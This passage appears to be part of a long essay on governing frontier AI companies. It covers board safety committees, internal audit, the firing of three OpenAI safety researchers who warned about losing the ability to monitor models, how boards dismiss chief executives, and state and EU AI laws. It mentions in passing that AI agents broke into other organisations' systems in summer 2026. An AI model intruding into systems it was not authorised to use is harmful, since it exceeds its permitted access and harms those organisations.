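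Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's seven founders, took over as the officer that month. A founder is harder to push aside than a hired executive, particularly a founder who helps direct the founders' 50.1% of the vote. But Kaplan has a founder's wealth and has worked with Dario Amodei for years. The arrangement protects well against one careless executive, but less well against a mistake that all the founders make.

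Anthropic's board also has a committee on safety and risk. A Delaware board can normally create a committee by resolution, give it some of the board's powers, and later change or dissolve it. Unless the charter or bylaws protect Anthropic's committee, four of the seven directors could therefore overrule it. OpenAI's committee is backed by an agreement with a state, but Anthropic's would depend on the trust, which can choose four directors who would support the committee.

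It is also unclear whether the committee can stop a release, because Stokel-Walker notes that Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say. In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Someone who did not write the report should judge whether the safeguards are being followed, and a board committee could do this if it had the staff.

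### Why directors depend on the person they oversee

Directors of a large company work part-time and learn about it mostly from papers that its managers write. The chief executive usually helps set the agenda, decides which employees present to the board, and influences those employees' pay and promotion. The board can end up badly informed even if nobody lies. A researcher may describe an alarming test result cautiously, her manager may cut the description to a sentence, and an executive may move that sentence to an appendix. OpenAI's former directors said they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

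Managers can also replace the people who produce the information. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, who ran the team that tested its models for catastrophic risks, to a job on AI reasoning (NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). OpenAI said he would still do core safety work, and nothing in the report shows that the move was a punishment. But a committee that relied on him would have had to start again with someone the managers had picked.

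Meta's Oversight Board ran into this problem despite unusually strong legal protection. Meta, then called Facebook, created the board to review decisions about what users may post, and paid $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 to fund it. The trustees formally appoint the members and can remove them for breaking a code of conduct, but not for how they decide a case. Meta must obey the board's rulings on individual posts unless that would break the law, though it can reject the board's broader recommendations. Meta can change the charter only if a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board agree.

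None of this guaranteed that the board knew what Facebook was doing. Facebook told it that a program giving prominent users special treatment applied to only a "small number of decisions". In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published leaked documents showing that the program had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. The board then complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming. It also disclosed that Facebook had answered 130 of the board's 156 questions about cases in full, 12 in part and 14 not at all.

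An AI safety committee would depend even more than the Oversight Board on what managers tell it. The Board mostly judges posts that people can already see, while a dangerous model may be visible only inside the company before its release.

### Independent sources of information

A second source of information helps the board only if it can catch problems the first one missed. Suppose managers tell the board about a serious problem 70% of the time, and an auditor working separately finds it 50% of the time. The board then misses 15% of serious problems instead of 30%. If the auditor only reads the managers' reports, the board still misses 30% but may feel safer.

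Schuett argues for such an auditor in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Internal auditors are employees, but they report directly to the board and are organisationally independent of senior management. In a model many large companies use, the managers who run an activity are the first line of defence against its risks. Risk and compliance specialists are the second, and internal audit is the third, which checks the other two. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resembles the second line, because the chief executive appoints it and acts on its advice.

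An internal auditor could take ten recent releases and, without repeating every test, check whether the tests happened before the release decision, whether the report to the board matched the raw results, and whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results. Schuett suggests that she could also be a contact for whistleblowers. He warns that audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise bad practice. That last condition is hard to meet because most people who understand the models work for the companies that build them.

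The idea had wide support early on. In spring 2023, Schuett and six colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts at AGI developers, universities and civil society groups for *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what developers should do, including that they should have an internal audit team and a board risk committee. Five practices, including testing for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models, each had 98% agreement. The survey shows only what a small, selected group thought in 2023. It's also a poor guide to priorities, because respondents could agree with every practice without saying what they would give up to adopt it.

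After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with risk governance as one of four main areas. According to the paper, new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, which gives directors a further reason to check that managers follow them.

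Protected reporting channels give the board information that auditors didn't think to look for. Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's account of how it complies with newer laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. That act requires large developers to give staff who manage the most serious risks an anonymous channel for reporting dangers, and to share the reports with directors at least once a quarter. Urgent reports need to arrive sooner, so a good channel would also send them straight to the committee's chair, bypassing the chief executive and the company's lawyers.

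The committee also needs staff who can follow up on what it hears, and Not For Private Gain could find none at the OpenAI Foundation. Even a small team would need access to unreleased models and enough computing power to test them. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, so checking its models properly is expensive. The board should set the committee's budget at least a year ahead so that managers can't cut it during a dispute.

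### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety and monitoring of its models. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. According to Financial Express, they wrote that their abrupt dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent assessors work inside the company, and to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models' reasoning.

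Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

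Balesni was working with other companies on the same problem. He said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied doing. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

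Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and she told the executive immediately after opening a sensitive message by mistake.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said it had also found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, but declined to describe it because they generally keep employment matters private. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes them as agreeing that the industry must preserve its ability to monitor models. Two days before the reply, a research executive had told staff, "We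 do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company that builds dangerous technology has good reasons to control sensitive information, and people who sincerely care about safety can still break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI has not published the evidence, and the accusers belonged to the management whose choices two of the researchers had been questioning. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers wrote that their outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". The directors should be able to check this claim easily, since they know whether they took part in those discussions.

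In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so it did not use the dismissals to abandon outside assessment altogether, as the researchers had feared it might. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that these agreements fall short of what Altman had promised. The effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff is harder to see, because there is no recent count of how many would publicly support a safety concern. The researchers say nearly 400 employees were willing to do so in July, when they signed a petition for an industry-wide slowdown.

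California's act would help in only some disputes of this kind. It protects safety staff from retaliation when they report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with power to act. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on that list. A developer that wants its researchers to speak frankly to evaluators should therefore give the researchers written permission specifying what they may share and with whom.

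The safety committee could also have a say before such a dismissal. Companies commonly need board approval to remove a chief internal auditor, because an auditor may become reluctant to report on managers who can dismiss them without it. An AGI developer could apply the same rule to a few senior safety researchers and to anyone who has recently reported a concern to the committee. Managers could suspend a suspected leaker's access immediately, but the committee's own lawyer would examine the evidence before the dismissal became final.

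## Dismissing a chief executive so that the decision holds

A safety committee with the power to halt a release still can't replace a chief executive who misleads it. That normally falls to the board, and most directors have never dismissed a chief executive. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), the economist Lucian Taylor noted that boards dismissed only about 2% of chief executives a year. His model matched that rate only if boards acted as if a replacement cost shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of that figure to chief executives' hold over their boards rather than to any real loss for shareholders.

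Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. They found that the chance of a dismissal doubled when an industry's performance fell from the 90th percentile to the 10th, although chief executives don't control how their industry performs. Boards seem to dismiss chief executives too rarely, and partly for the wrong reasons. Neither study measured how often a dismissal fails to hold, so the best evidence on that comes from individual companies.

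### Market Basket dismisses the same man twice

Market Basket is a family-owned supermarket chain in New England with 90 stores and more than 30,000 employees. Arthur T. Demoulas became its chief executive in 2008. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026), who was also the trial judge in the Allegro case, found that Demoulas ran the business very well but saw little need for a board. Demoulas told the directors in 2012 that "there's only one boss in the company."

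In June 2014 a relative of Arthur T. Demoulas, chief executive of the supermarket chain Market Basket, switched sides in a long family feud and gave his cousins a majority of the votes. They replaced two directors, and the new board dismissed him for withholding information and refusing to meet with the board. Employees walked out for weeks, customers boycotted the stores and many suppliers stopped filling orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. The board kept its formal authority throughout. The revolt ended because the cousins agreed in August to sell their shares for $1.6 billion to Demoulas and his three sisters, who reinstated him.

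By 2019 the sisters had also had enough of him. Together they held about 61% of the shares to his 28%, and over nearly five years they put three outsiders on the five-member board. In August 2024 the directors gave him five written requests: budgets, a say over building projects above $10 million, presentations from other managers, no celebration of the 2014 revolt, and a successor from outside the next generation of the family. He did almost nothing about them. At a meeting in January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would dismiss him despite the company's strong results.

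The three outsiders then started to prepare. One asked a retired executive from another business whether he would serve as interim chief executive, and two of them asked a former Market Basket manager whether staff would walk out again. In April two people told them that Demoulas's lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. They also learned that Demoulas, without telling the board, had paid staff $15 million in bonuses to thank them for 2014. They hired lawyers and three public relations firms, and drafted their statements. Because they expected another director to warn Demoulas, they formed an executive committee of just themselves, with all the board's powers.

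On 28 May 2025 the board suspended Demoulas with pay while its lawyers investigated. It also suspended his lieutenants, two of his children and his brother-in-law. Demoulas fought back through a publicist, whose firm published the directors' contact details on a website, and the directors received death threats. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company properties to seek support until the company obtained an injunction. A newspaper column called for a boycott. But a group of executives kept the business running, and Laster records no repeat of the store closures. The board dismissed Demoulas on 9 September, after the investigation and a failed mediation, and made the finance chief interim chief executive. In April 2026 the court upheld both the suspension and the dismissal.

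The most important difference was probably ownership. In 2014 the revolt only had to hurt the cousins until they preferred to sell, and Demoulas's side was ready to buy. In 2025 the directors had the support of owners who held a solid majority and had no plan to sell. It also helped that the directors removed the likely organisers before a walkout could begin, that a suspension gave staff a reason to wait for the findings, and that the company had managers willing to run it without Demoulas. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed, and staff may simply have been less eager for a second fight.

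An AGI developer's board could copy Market Basket's preparation but would find it harder to get the same outcome. Market Basket's workers could shut the stores, but no rival was offering to hire them all and replace their shares. If an AI company's board suspended the chief executive's closest allies, it might also be suspending the people who know the models best.

### Uber's investors act together

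Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, lost his job in June 2017 without a board vote. Complaints of sexual harassment at the company had led to an outside investigation, and he had gone on leave. A week later, five large investors gave him a letter demanding that he resign. The New York Times reported that they held about 40% of the votes. He negotiated for several hours and then agreed to resign.

More than 1,000 Uber employees soon signed a petition for Travis Kalanick's return, but that was less than a tenth of the workforce, and the investors did not give in. Uber announced a new chief executive in August. Uber's main funders supported Kalanick's removal, whereas OpenAI's opposed Sam Altman's. Uber's staff had also already seen the results of an inquiry, and nobody had offered to hire them all.

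Kalanick's resignation was weak because he stayed on the board and had the right to fill further seats. Benchmark, one of the five investors, sued him over that right in August, and in September he used it to appoint two directors without consulting the other directors. A board negotiating a resignation should settle the founder's seat and appointment rights in the same document.

Directors at an AGI developer can't count on this kind of help from investors. Kalanick's scandals threatened the value of the investors' shares, but a chief executive who hides safety problems may be making investors richer, at least for a while.

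### What a Delaware court will uphold

Delaware judges reviewing a contested dismissal check whether the directors had the power to act and followed the rules on meetings and votes, and then whether they used that power fairly. Under section 225 of the state's corporation law, a shareholder, a director or an officer whose post is in dispute can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who validly holds it. These cases are narrow and move faster than ordinary lawsuits. Market Basket's directors brought such a case themselves to have the court confirm the chief executive's dismissal.

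By the time of the trial, nobody disputed that the directors had followed the rules. Demoulas had to prove that they had acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters, and he failed. The court applied the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and believed they were helping the company. Unless the other side disproves this, the decision only has to be rational. Laster held that the directors could act on secondhand reports of a walkout and decide for themselves how much to investigate first. The rule makes a careful dismissal hard to overturn, but it also protects many mistaken dismissals.

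Even a fast court case takes months. Eldon Klaassen sued Allegro in June 2013, got a ruling in October and finished his appeal the following March, whereas Sam Altman was back at OpenAI in five days. While a case is pending, a court can issue a status quo order, which usually leaves the current managers in charge of ordinary business and forbids major changes. The court kept part of one in force at Allegro during Klaassen's appeal, and Morris James notes that the court explained how a judge may restrain a board that has already won at trial. No order can make researchers keep working for a board they reject, and a standard one wouldn't specify who may release a model, start a large training run or copy the weights. An AGI developer's lawyers should draft terms covering those three actions before a dispute.

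**Adlerstein v. Wertheimer.** A founder who learns that the directors plan to dismiss him may be able to replace them before they vote. Adlerstein, the founder and chief executive of SpectruMedix, controlled more than 70% of its votes. In 2001 the company was running out of cash, an internal investigation had upheld a sexual harassment complaint against him, and three of the four department heads were planning to quit. The other two directors, Wertheimer and Mencher, found an investor who would put in money only if Adlerstein left. They called a special meeting for 9 July and told him it would cover the company's finances and some other business, but they didn't tell him about the investor's offer or their plan to dismiss him.

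At the meeting they handed him the terms, outvoted him two to one, issued the investor enough stock to control the company, and dismissed him. In 2002 the Court of Chancery ruled against them. It accepted that they had acted in good faith and that the bylaws did not entitle him to an agenda. But it held that they had kept the plan from him to stop him from using his votes, and that he should have had the chance to use them.

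In *Klaassen v. Allegro*, the dismissed chief executive relied on four earlier cases. Cleary Gottlieb's *Terminating the CEO* describes his position as a claim that a "super-director", someone who could change the board's membership, has a special right to be warned. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because Allegro's directors had dismissed him at a regular meeting, which needs no notice. Their earlier conference calls did not count as secret special meetings because the directors made no official decision during the calls.

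Klaassen also complained of deception. Raymond Hood, his eventual successor, had asked him by email to bring the general counsel to the meeting to discuss the investors' shares, when the real reason was to carry out the dismissal. Laster had found that the email did not affect whether Klaassen attended. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the email was improper. It held that deception would at most make the vote "voidable", meaning it stood unless a court set it aside. Klaassen had accepted his removal by helping Hood settle in, negotiating a consulting contract, and signing a document that took Hood off the audit committee because Hood was now chief executive.

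The courts have since drawn the line at deception. In *Bäcker v. Palisades* (2021), a founder and his father got the director they needed for a quorum to attend a regular meeting by pretending to support its agenda. They then dismissed the new chief executive and gave the founder his job. The Supreme Court agreed that the vote could not stand because, in a passage Morris James quotes, they had chosen "to secretly plan an ambush after feigning support". Laster, a judge, considers *Adlerstein* wrongly decided and effectively overruled, but the Supreme Court has treated it as an example of deception and has not rejected its result.

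If a founder could block the vote, directors are safest dismissing the chief executive at a regular meeting, staying silent about the plan beforehand and saying nothing false. They shouldn't invent a reason for a lawyer to attend. They won't need a reason if the board's lawyer attends every meeting and the board always holds a session without the chief executive. Monthly regular meetings keep the wait short. A special meeting is riskier because its notice must either warn the founder or leave out the meeting's real business, which can undo the vote.

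A board gains little by dismissing a founder without warning if the founder can replace the directors immediately afterwards. Shareholders of a Delaware company can usually act in writing without a meeting, as the Demoulas sisters did when they changed directors. Anthropic's founders can't remove the directors whom its trust elects, so warning a founder before a dismissal would be less dangerous there.

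### Nine steps, in order

1. **Establish the grounds and write them down.** The directors have to choose between acting on the complaints they have and checking them first. Checking takes weeks and may alert the chief executive, but unchecked complaints leave the board with little to show anyone. Market Basket's five requests were useful because a stranger could later see whether Demoulas had met them. The record should also separate his conduct from the company's results, which may owe more to the industry. It is a bad sign if every allegation comes from the same person.

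2. **Take independent legal advice.** The general counsel usually works for the chief executive, so the directors need their own lawyers. They must also decide whether the same firm should investigate. Using one firm is quicker and keeps the circle small. But Quinn Emanuel investigated Demoulas and then represented the directors against him in court, which gave his supporters an obvious reason to doubt its findings. A second firm adds cost and another possible leak. The directors should worry if their lawyers are only collecting facts that support a decision already made.

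3. **Check notice, quorum and votes.** The count should leave out the least certain director. If the motion then fails, the board can go ahead with a fragile majority or wait for a larger one and risk losing the majority it has. A director who keeps asking what the others think is probably not a safe vote.

4. **Secure a successor who has agreed to stay.** An insider knows the staff but may be loyal to the chief executive, while an outsider may have no support at all. Either way, asking reveals the plan. The directors should still ask whether the candidate would take the job, defend the dismissal to the staff, and remain for six months if colleagues threatened to resign. Someone who agrees with all the complaints but avoids those questions has not agreed to anything.

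5. **Decide whom to tell beforehand.** The directors need a list of names with a time beside each, because a major supplier may need an hour's warning and a successor several weeks'. Each name increases the risk of a leak. The plan has probably leaked if the chief executive starts asking directors how they would vote or postpones a regular meeting.

6. **Prepare a statement of reasons.** A vague statement is legally safer, but staff can't judge it. A specific one might lead to a defamation claim or expose a witness. One or two incidents that the board can prove are usually enough. Michael Keyes, one of Market Basket's directors, told a newspaper that Demoulas had reportedly said he would rather "burn it all down" than not be in charge. He admitted at trial that he didn't know who had told him this. If two directors give different answers to the same question, the statement isn't ready.

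7. **Reassure staff about pay and equity.** On the first day, employees should learn in writing what will happen to their salaries, their unvested shares and any planned share sale. In the earlier worked example, an indefinite delay to a sale made an employee much readier to join a mass resignation. A guarantee could be expensive, and the board can't promise a sale that depends on outside buyers. The danger sign is managers asking about the sale more often than about the reasons for the dismissal.

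8. **Speak to investors and computing suppliers.** The directors should call them personally and ask for a promise to keep supplying money and computers under a new leader. The price may be some influence over the choice of that leader. A promise not to hire the company's staff would be even more valuable, but US competition law restricts such agreements between employers, so the lawyers would have to approve it. The board is in trouble if a supplier has talked to the dismissed chief executive before returning its call.

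9. **Fix in advance what would justify reversal.** The directors might agree to reinstate the chief executive if an outside investigator found the main allegations false, or if too few people remained to guard the models safely. They might also agree that a petition alone would not be enough. If opponents learned the staffing number they would try to reach it, so it should stay confidential. Directors who begin discussing terms that none of them had considered before the vote are probably giving way to pressure.

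### Secrecy or consultation

The fifth step, secrecy, is the hardest because the people whose help the board most needs are often the most likely to tell the chief executive. Secrecy prevents him from replacing directors, pressing witnesses to change their stories or organising the staff before the vote. It also protects the company's money and code, which was the main worry at Allegro. If the complaints are wrong, secrecy spares him a damaging rumour.

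Consultation lets the directors find out whether they are right. A witness may describe an incident differently from the person who reported it, and the chief executive may have a good explanation. Delaware judges have long reasoned that an absent director might have changed his colleagues' minds. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court said it was reluctant to encourage board factions to make "Pearl Harbor-like plans". Consultation also shows the directors, while they can still change course, how a successor, an investor or a supplier would react.

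Whether to keep the plan secret depends on what the chief executive could do with a week's warning. Adlerstein could have replaced both of the other directors. Altman had no shareholders to turn to in 2023, but he needed only one of the four directors to change sides. That was a reason for secrecy, but also a reason to doubt the plan, because a director he could win over the week before the vote might be just as easy to win over the week after.

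Directors can keep some parts of a dismissal secret for longer than others. Hood told Klaassen in July 2012 that three votes could remove him, and in September he and another director warned Klaassen that his job was in danger. They hid only the decision and its date. Market Basket's directors were open about their complaints for months, prepared the suspension in secret over several weeks, and consulted widely after Demoulas had left the building. Their lawyers interviewed 24 current and former employees, including Demoulas.

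A board at an AGI developer could do the same on a shorter timetable. It would put its complaints to the chief executive in writing, plan a suspension in secret, and announce an outside inquiry with an end date perhaps 30 days away. The strongest objection is that staff might treat a suspension as a dismissal and revolt immediately. The chief executive would also have a month to organise them, and Demoulas used his time well. But staff would have less to accept than in a dismissal, because they would only have to wait. The chief executive would also still be an employee, so he would have to resign before he could take a job at a rival. If he resigned during the inquiry, his supporters might find it harder to demand his return.

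### The steps in November 2023

An early legal commentary on the OpenAI crisis in LegalTech News doubted that the directors had properly considered how others would react. The table adds what later testimony and WilmerHale's inquiry revealed.

| Step | Taken, omitted or unknown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds and record | Partly taken | Ilya Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, but most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati and nobody checked them independently |
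| Independent legal advice | Unknown | LegalTech News found it unclear whether the board had consulted anyone |
| Notice, quorum and votes | Taken | Four of six directors agreed, with no vote to spare |
| Successor | Mostly omitted | Murati took the job but wanted Altman to stay |
| Whom to tell | Taken | The directors chose near-total secrecy; Microsoft heard minutes before the public |
| Statement of reasons | Partly taken | The statement accused Altman of a lack of candor but gave no example |
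| Pay and equity | Apparently omitted | Staff had no public assurance about the planned share sale |
| Investors and suppliers | Omitted before the vote | The directors bargained with them only after the backlash began |
| Grounds for reversal | Unknown | The directors were discussing Altman's return the next day |

The lack of a successor who would defend the decision probably did the most damage. If Murati had defended it, staff would have heard the case from someone they worked with. If the directors had talked frankly with her beforehand, they would have learned that she wouldn't, and they could have delayed the vote or found someone else.

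The board's next mistake was failing to prepare Microsoft. If the directors had called earlier, they would have learned that Microsoft might hire OpenAI's staff, and Microsoft might have waited a few days for an inquiry before making its offer. The call might still not have won its support. The board also made matters worse by saying nothing about the share sale, although it could not have forced the buyers to go ahead.

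WilmerHale later found that the directors had acted within their discretion, so better legal advice would probably not have changed whether the vote was valid. But an experienced lawyer might have asked them to interview Murati properly before the board met, which would have tested both the evidence and the choice of successor.

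## Placing checks outside the company

A board that dismisses a chief executive still needs the company's staff, investors and computing suppliers, while a government agency doesn't. This is the main argument for giving an outside body the last word on a few decisions, such as whether to release a dangerous model. If a regulator had forbidden OpenAI to release a model in November 2023, 745 employees could have signed a letter against the order, but they couldn't have made the officials resign by threatening to join Microsoft. They could have lobbied politicians, which is slower and usually more public.

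One good objection to outside checks is that outsiders may not know enough. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion piece by an adviser to the nuclear industry's safety institute, warns that review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". Outside checks can also be too slow. Britain's competition authority took almost six months on the Inflection case, while OpenAI's board lost control in five days. An agency could act faster if it could freeze a release first and investigate afterwards, but it would then sometimes freeze harmless models on weak evidence.

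Politicians might also use the power for their own ends. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary federal review of frontier models before their release, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed, according to Fortune (2026). The administration kept the review's rules private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the rules. While the rules stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials go easier on a company whose leader they like. A dismissed chief executive with friends in government might even get officials to use the review against the directors who dismissed him.

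Companies also worry that inspectors will leak company methods. The usual remedy is confidentiality, but that makes it harder for the public to see whether the inspectors do their job well.

All four objections are weaker against a narrow power than a broad one. An agency that can only delay a release for 60 days, and has to publish its reasons, needs less expertise than one that runs the company. It can also do less damage if a politician captures it.

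### What the law allows today

Illinois, California and New York have each passed a law on frontier AI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that each law covers any developer whose models people in the state can use, which includes practically every major developer. Developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

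Illinois goes furthest. Its SB 315 requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, which must cover internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). If a chief executive skipped a review that the framework required, an auditor could find out without relying on him, but the board might hear about it a year late. The company also writes the framework, so a chief executive could loosen the rules during a dispute, although the company would have to publish and justify any material change within 30 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

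The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves the public to judge them. The state does not decide which models are acceptable. According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can pursue them. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, or about $3 million every two hours.

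Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. Illinois also goes beyond California's whistleblower protection by requiring monthly updates for employees who report anonymously inside the company and giving them access to a state hotline. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

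The European Union has stronger powers. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue), whichever is higher. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, and it has no power over a model that a company sells only in America or keeps for its own researchers.

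| Law | Can an outsider stop a release under it? | Does it protect a dissenting employee? | Does it protect a dissenting director? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Yes, with an anonymous channel and a state hotline | Not an outside director, as far as its published summaries indicate |
| California's frontier AI act | No | Yes, if the employee manages serious risks and uses an approved route | Not an outside director |
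| New York's RAISE Act | No | No, though general employment law may help | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | Yes, through the EU's whistleblower directive | Yes, including non-executive directors who report a breach |

The directive's protection for directors is unusual, but it may not help a director of a Delaware company who lives in San Francisco. It also covers only reports of breaches, so it would not protect a director who loses a seat for voting against the chief executive.

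American law therefore provides little outside check during a crisis. OpenAI's agreement with California comes closest to providing a power to stop a release, but it leaves that power with a committee of the Foundation's own directors.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, Dario Amodei called for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside an AI developer and check that it understood its risks. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November.

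An embedded evaluator should learn about a problem much sooner than an annual auditor. But evaluators work under contracts that a company can end or decline to renew. They also depend on employees being willing to talk to them, and OpenAI had just dismissed a researcher over how he communicated with one of the assessors it later signed. Directors could strengthen the arrangement by giving evaluators the right to address the board without management present, and by requiring the safety committee's consent before anyone ends their access.

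The other promise was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. It is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will test both, and an independent committee of the board will read the audit reports and make sure any problems are fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

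CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. They agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January as well.

If the companies keep these promises, the accord could give directors a source of information besides their own executives, which OpenAI's board lacked in November 2023. But the auditor can't stop a release, and the committee's independence depends on who chooses its members. At Meta and SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk can replace most or all of the directors who would serve on it.

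A company that broke the accord might still face legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and it could accuse a company of deception for advertising an independent audit it never had. This is an inference from the agency's general powers, and nobody has tested it on the accord.

### The nuclear industry and Peach Bottom

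Outsiders without any legal power over a company have sometimes helped to change its leaders. The best-documented case involves the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, inspect and grade each plant and report the results to the chief executive, but keep the grades confidential. Claims Journal (2010) quotes an industry executive as saying, "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

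Philadelphia Electric responded much less well. In December 1984, INPO warned its chief executive, James Everett, and its president, John Austin, that performance at their Peach Bottom plant was declining. A year later INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant its lowest grade. Federal regulators raised similar concerns. The company made plans and reorganised, but the problems continued.

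In late 1986 the company brought in six General Electric engineers to sit with the control room crews and make them more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to management without success, then told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, that they had seen operators sleeping on duty. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

Pate's chronology records no briefing for the company's directors until that August, when a board committee asked for one. Pate told them that the shutdown had not changed how headquarters managed its nuclear plants. Everett still seemed not to accept this in October, when he asked an INPO team, in effect, why it was raising problems when the company had just reorganised.

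On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the committee again. He blamed corporate management and said that plant staff had lost their jobs while apparently nobody at headquarters had been held accountable. He sent copies for every director and asked the company to share the letter with its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988). Four days later the company announced Austin's early retirement.

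In an NRC document, *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report*, Linville (1988) describes the change as a response to INPO's letter. In March the board elected as president Joseph Paquette, a former company executive who had left for another utility. It also announced that Everett would retire in April and Paquette would succeed him as chief executive, according to a press release that Paquette (1988) sent to the regulator. Everett stayed on the board and chaired its executive committee. Since both men formally retired, it is hard to tell how much the directors pushed them.

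INPO could not dismiss either man, but its letter was powerful because others could make it expensive for the company to ignore. Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, wrote that the regulator would not allow a restart until it was satisfied about public safety. Meanwhile, Philadelphia Electric had to buy replacement electricity, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) recorded state officials' objections to charging customers for it. The company's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), received INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of cover.

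This is almost the reverse of what happened at OpenAI, where the board had a strong reason to reinstate Altman because doing so ended the threat that staff would leave. Reinstating Austin would not have restarted the reactors, and might have kept them shut for longer.

Peer review on its own worked less well in this case. INPO warned the company for more than two years without getting the plant fixed, and it took its early warnings to the executives it was criticising. The six engineers worked in the control room, much as evaluators might work inside an AI developer, and they made a difference only because they could go to a regulator with the power to shut the plant. An AI evaluator would likewise need access to the directors and to someone outside the company with real power.

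### Whether AI has the same leverage

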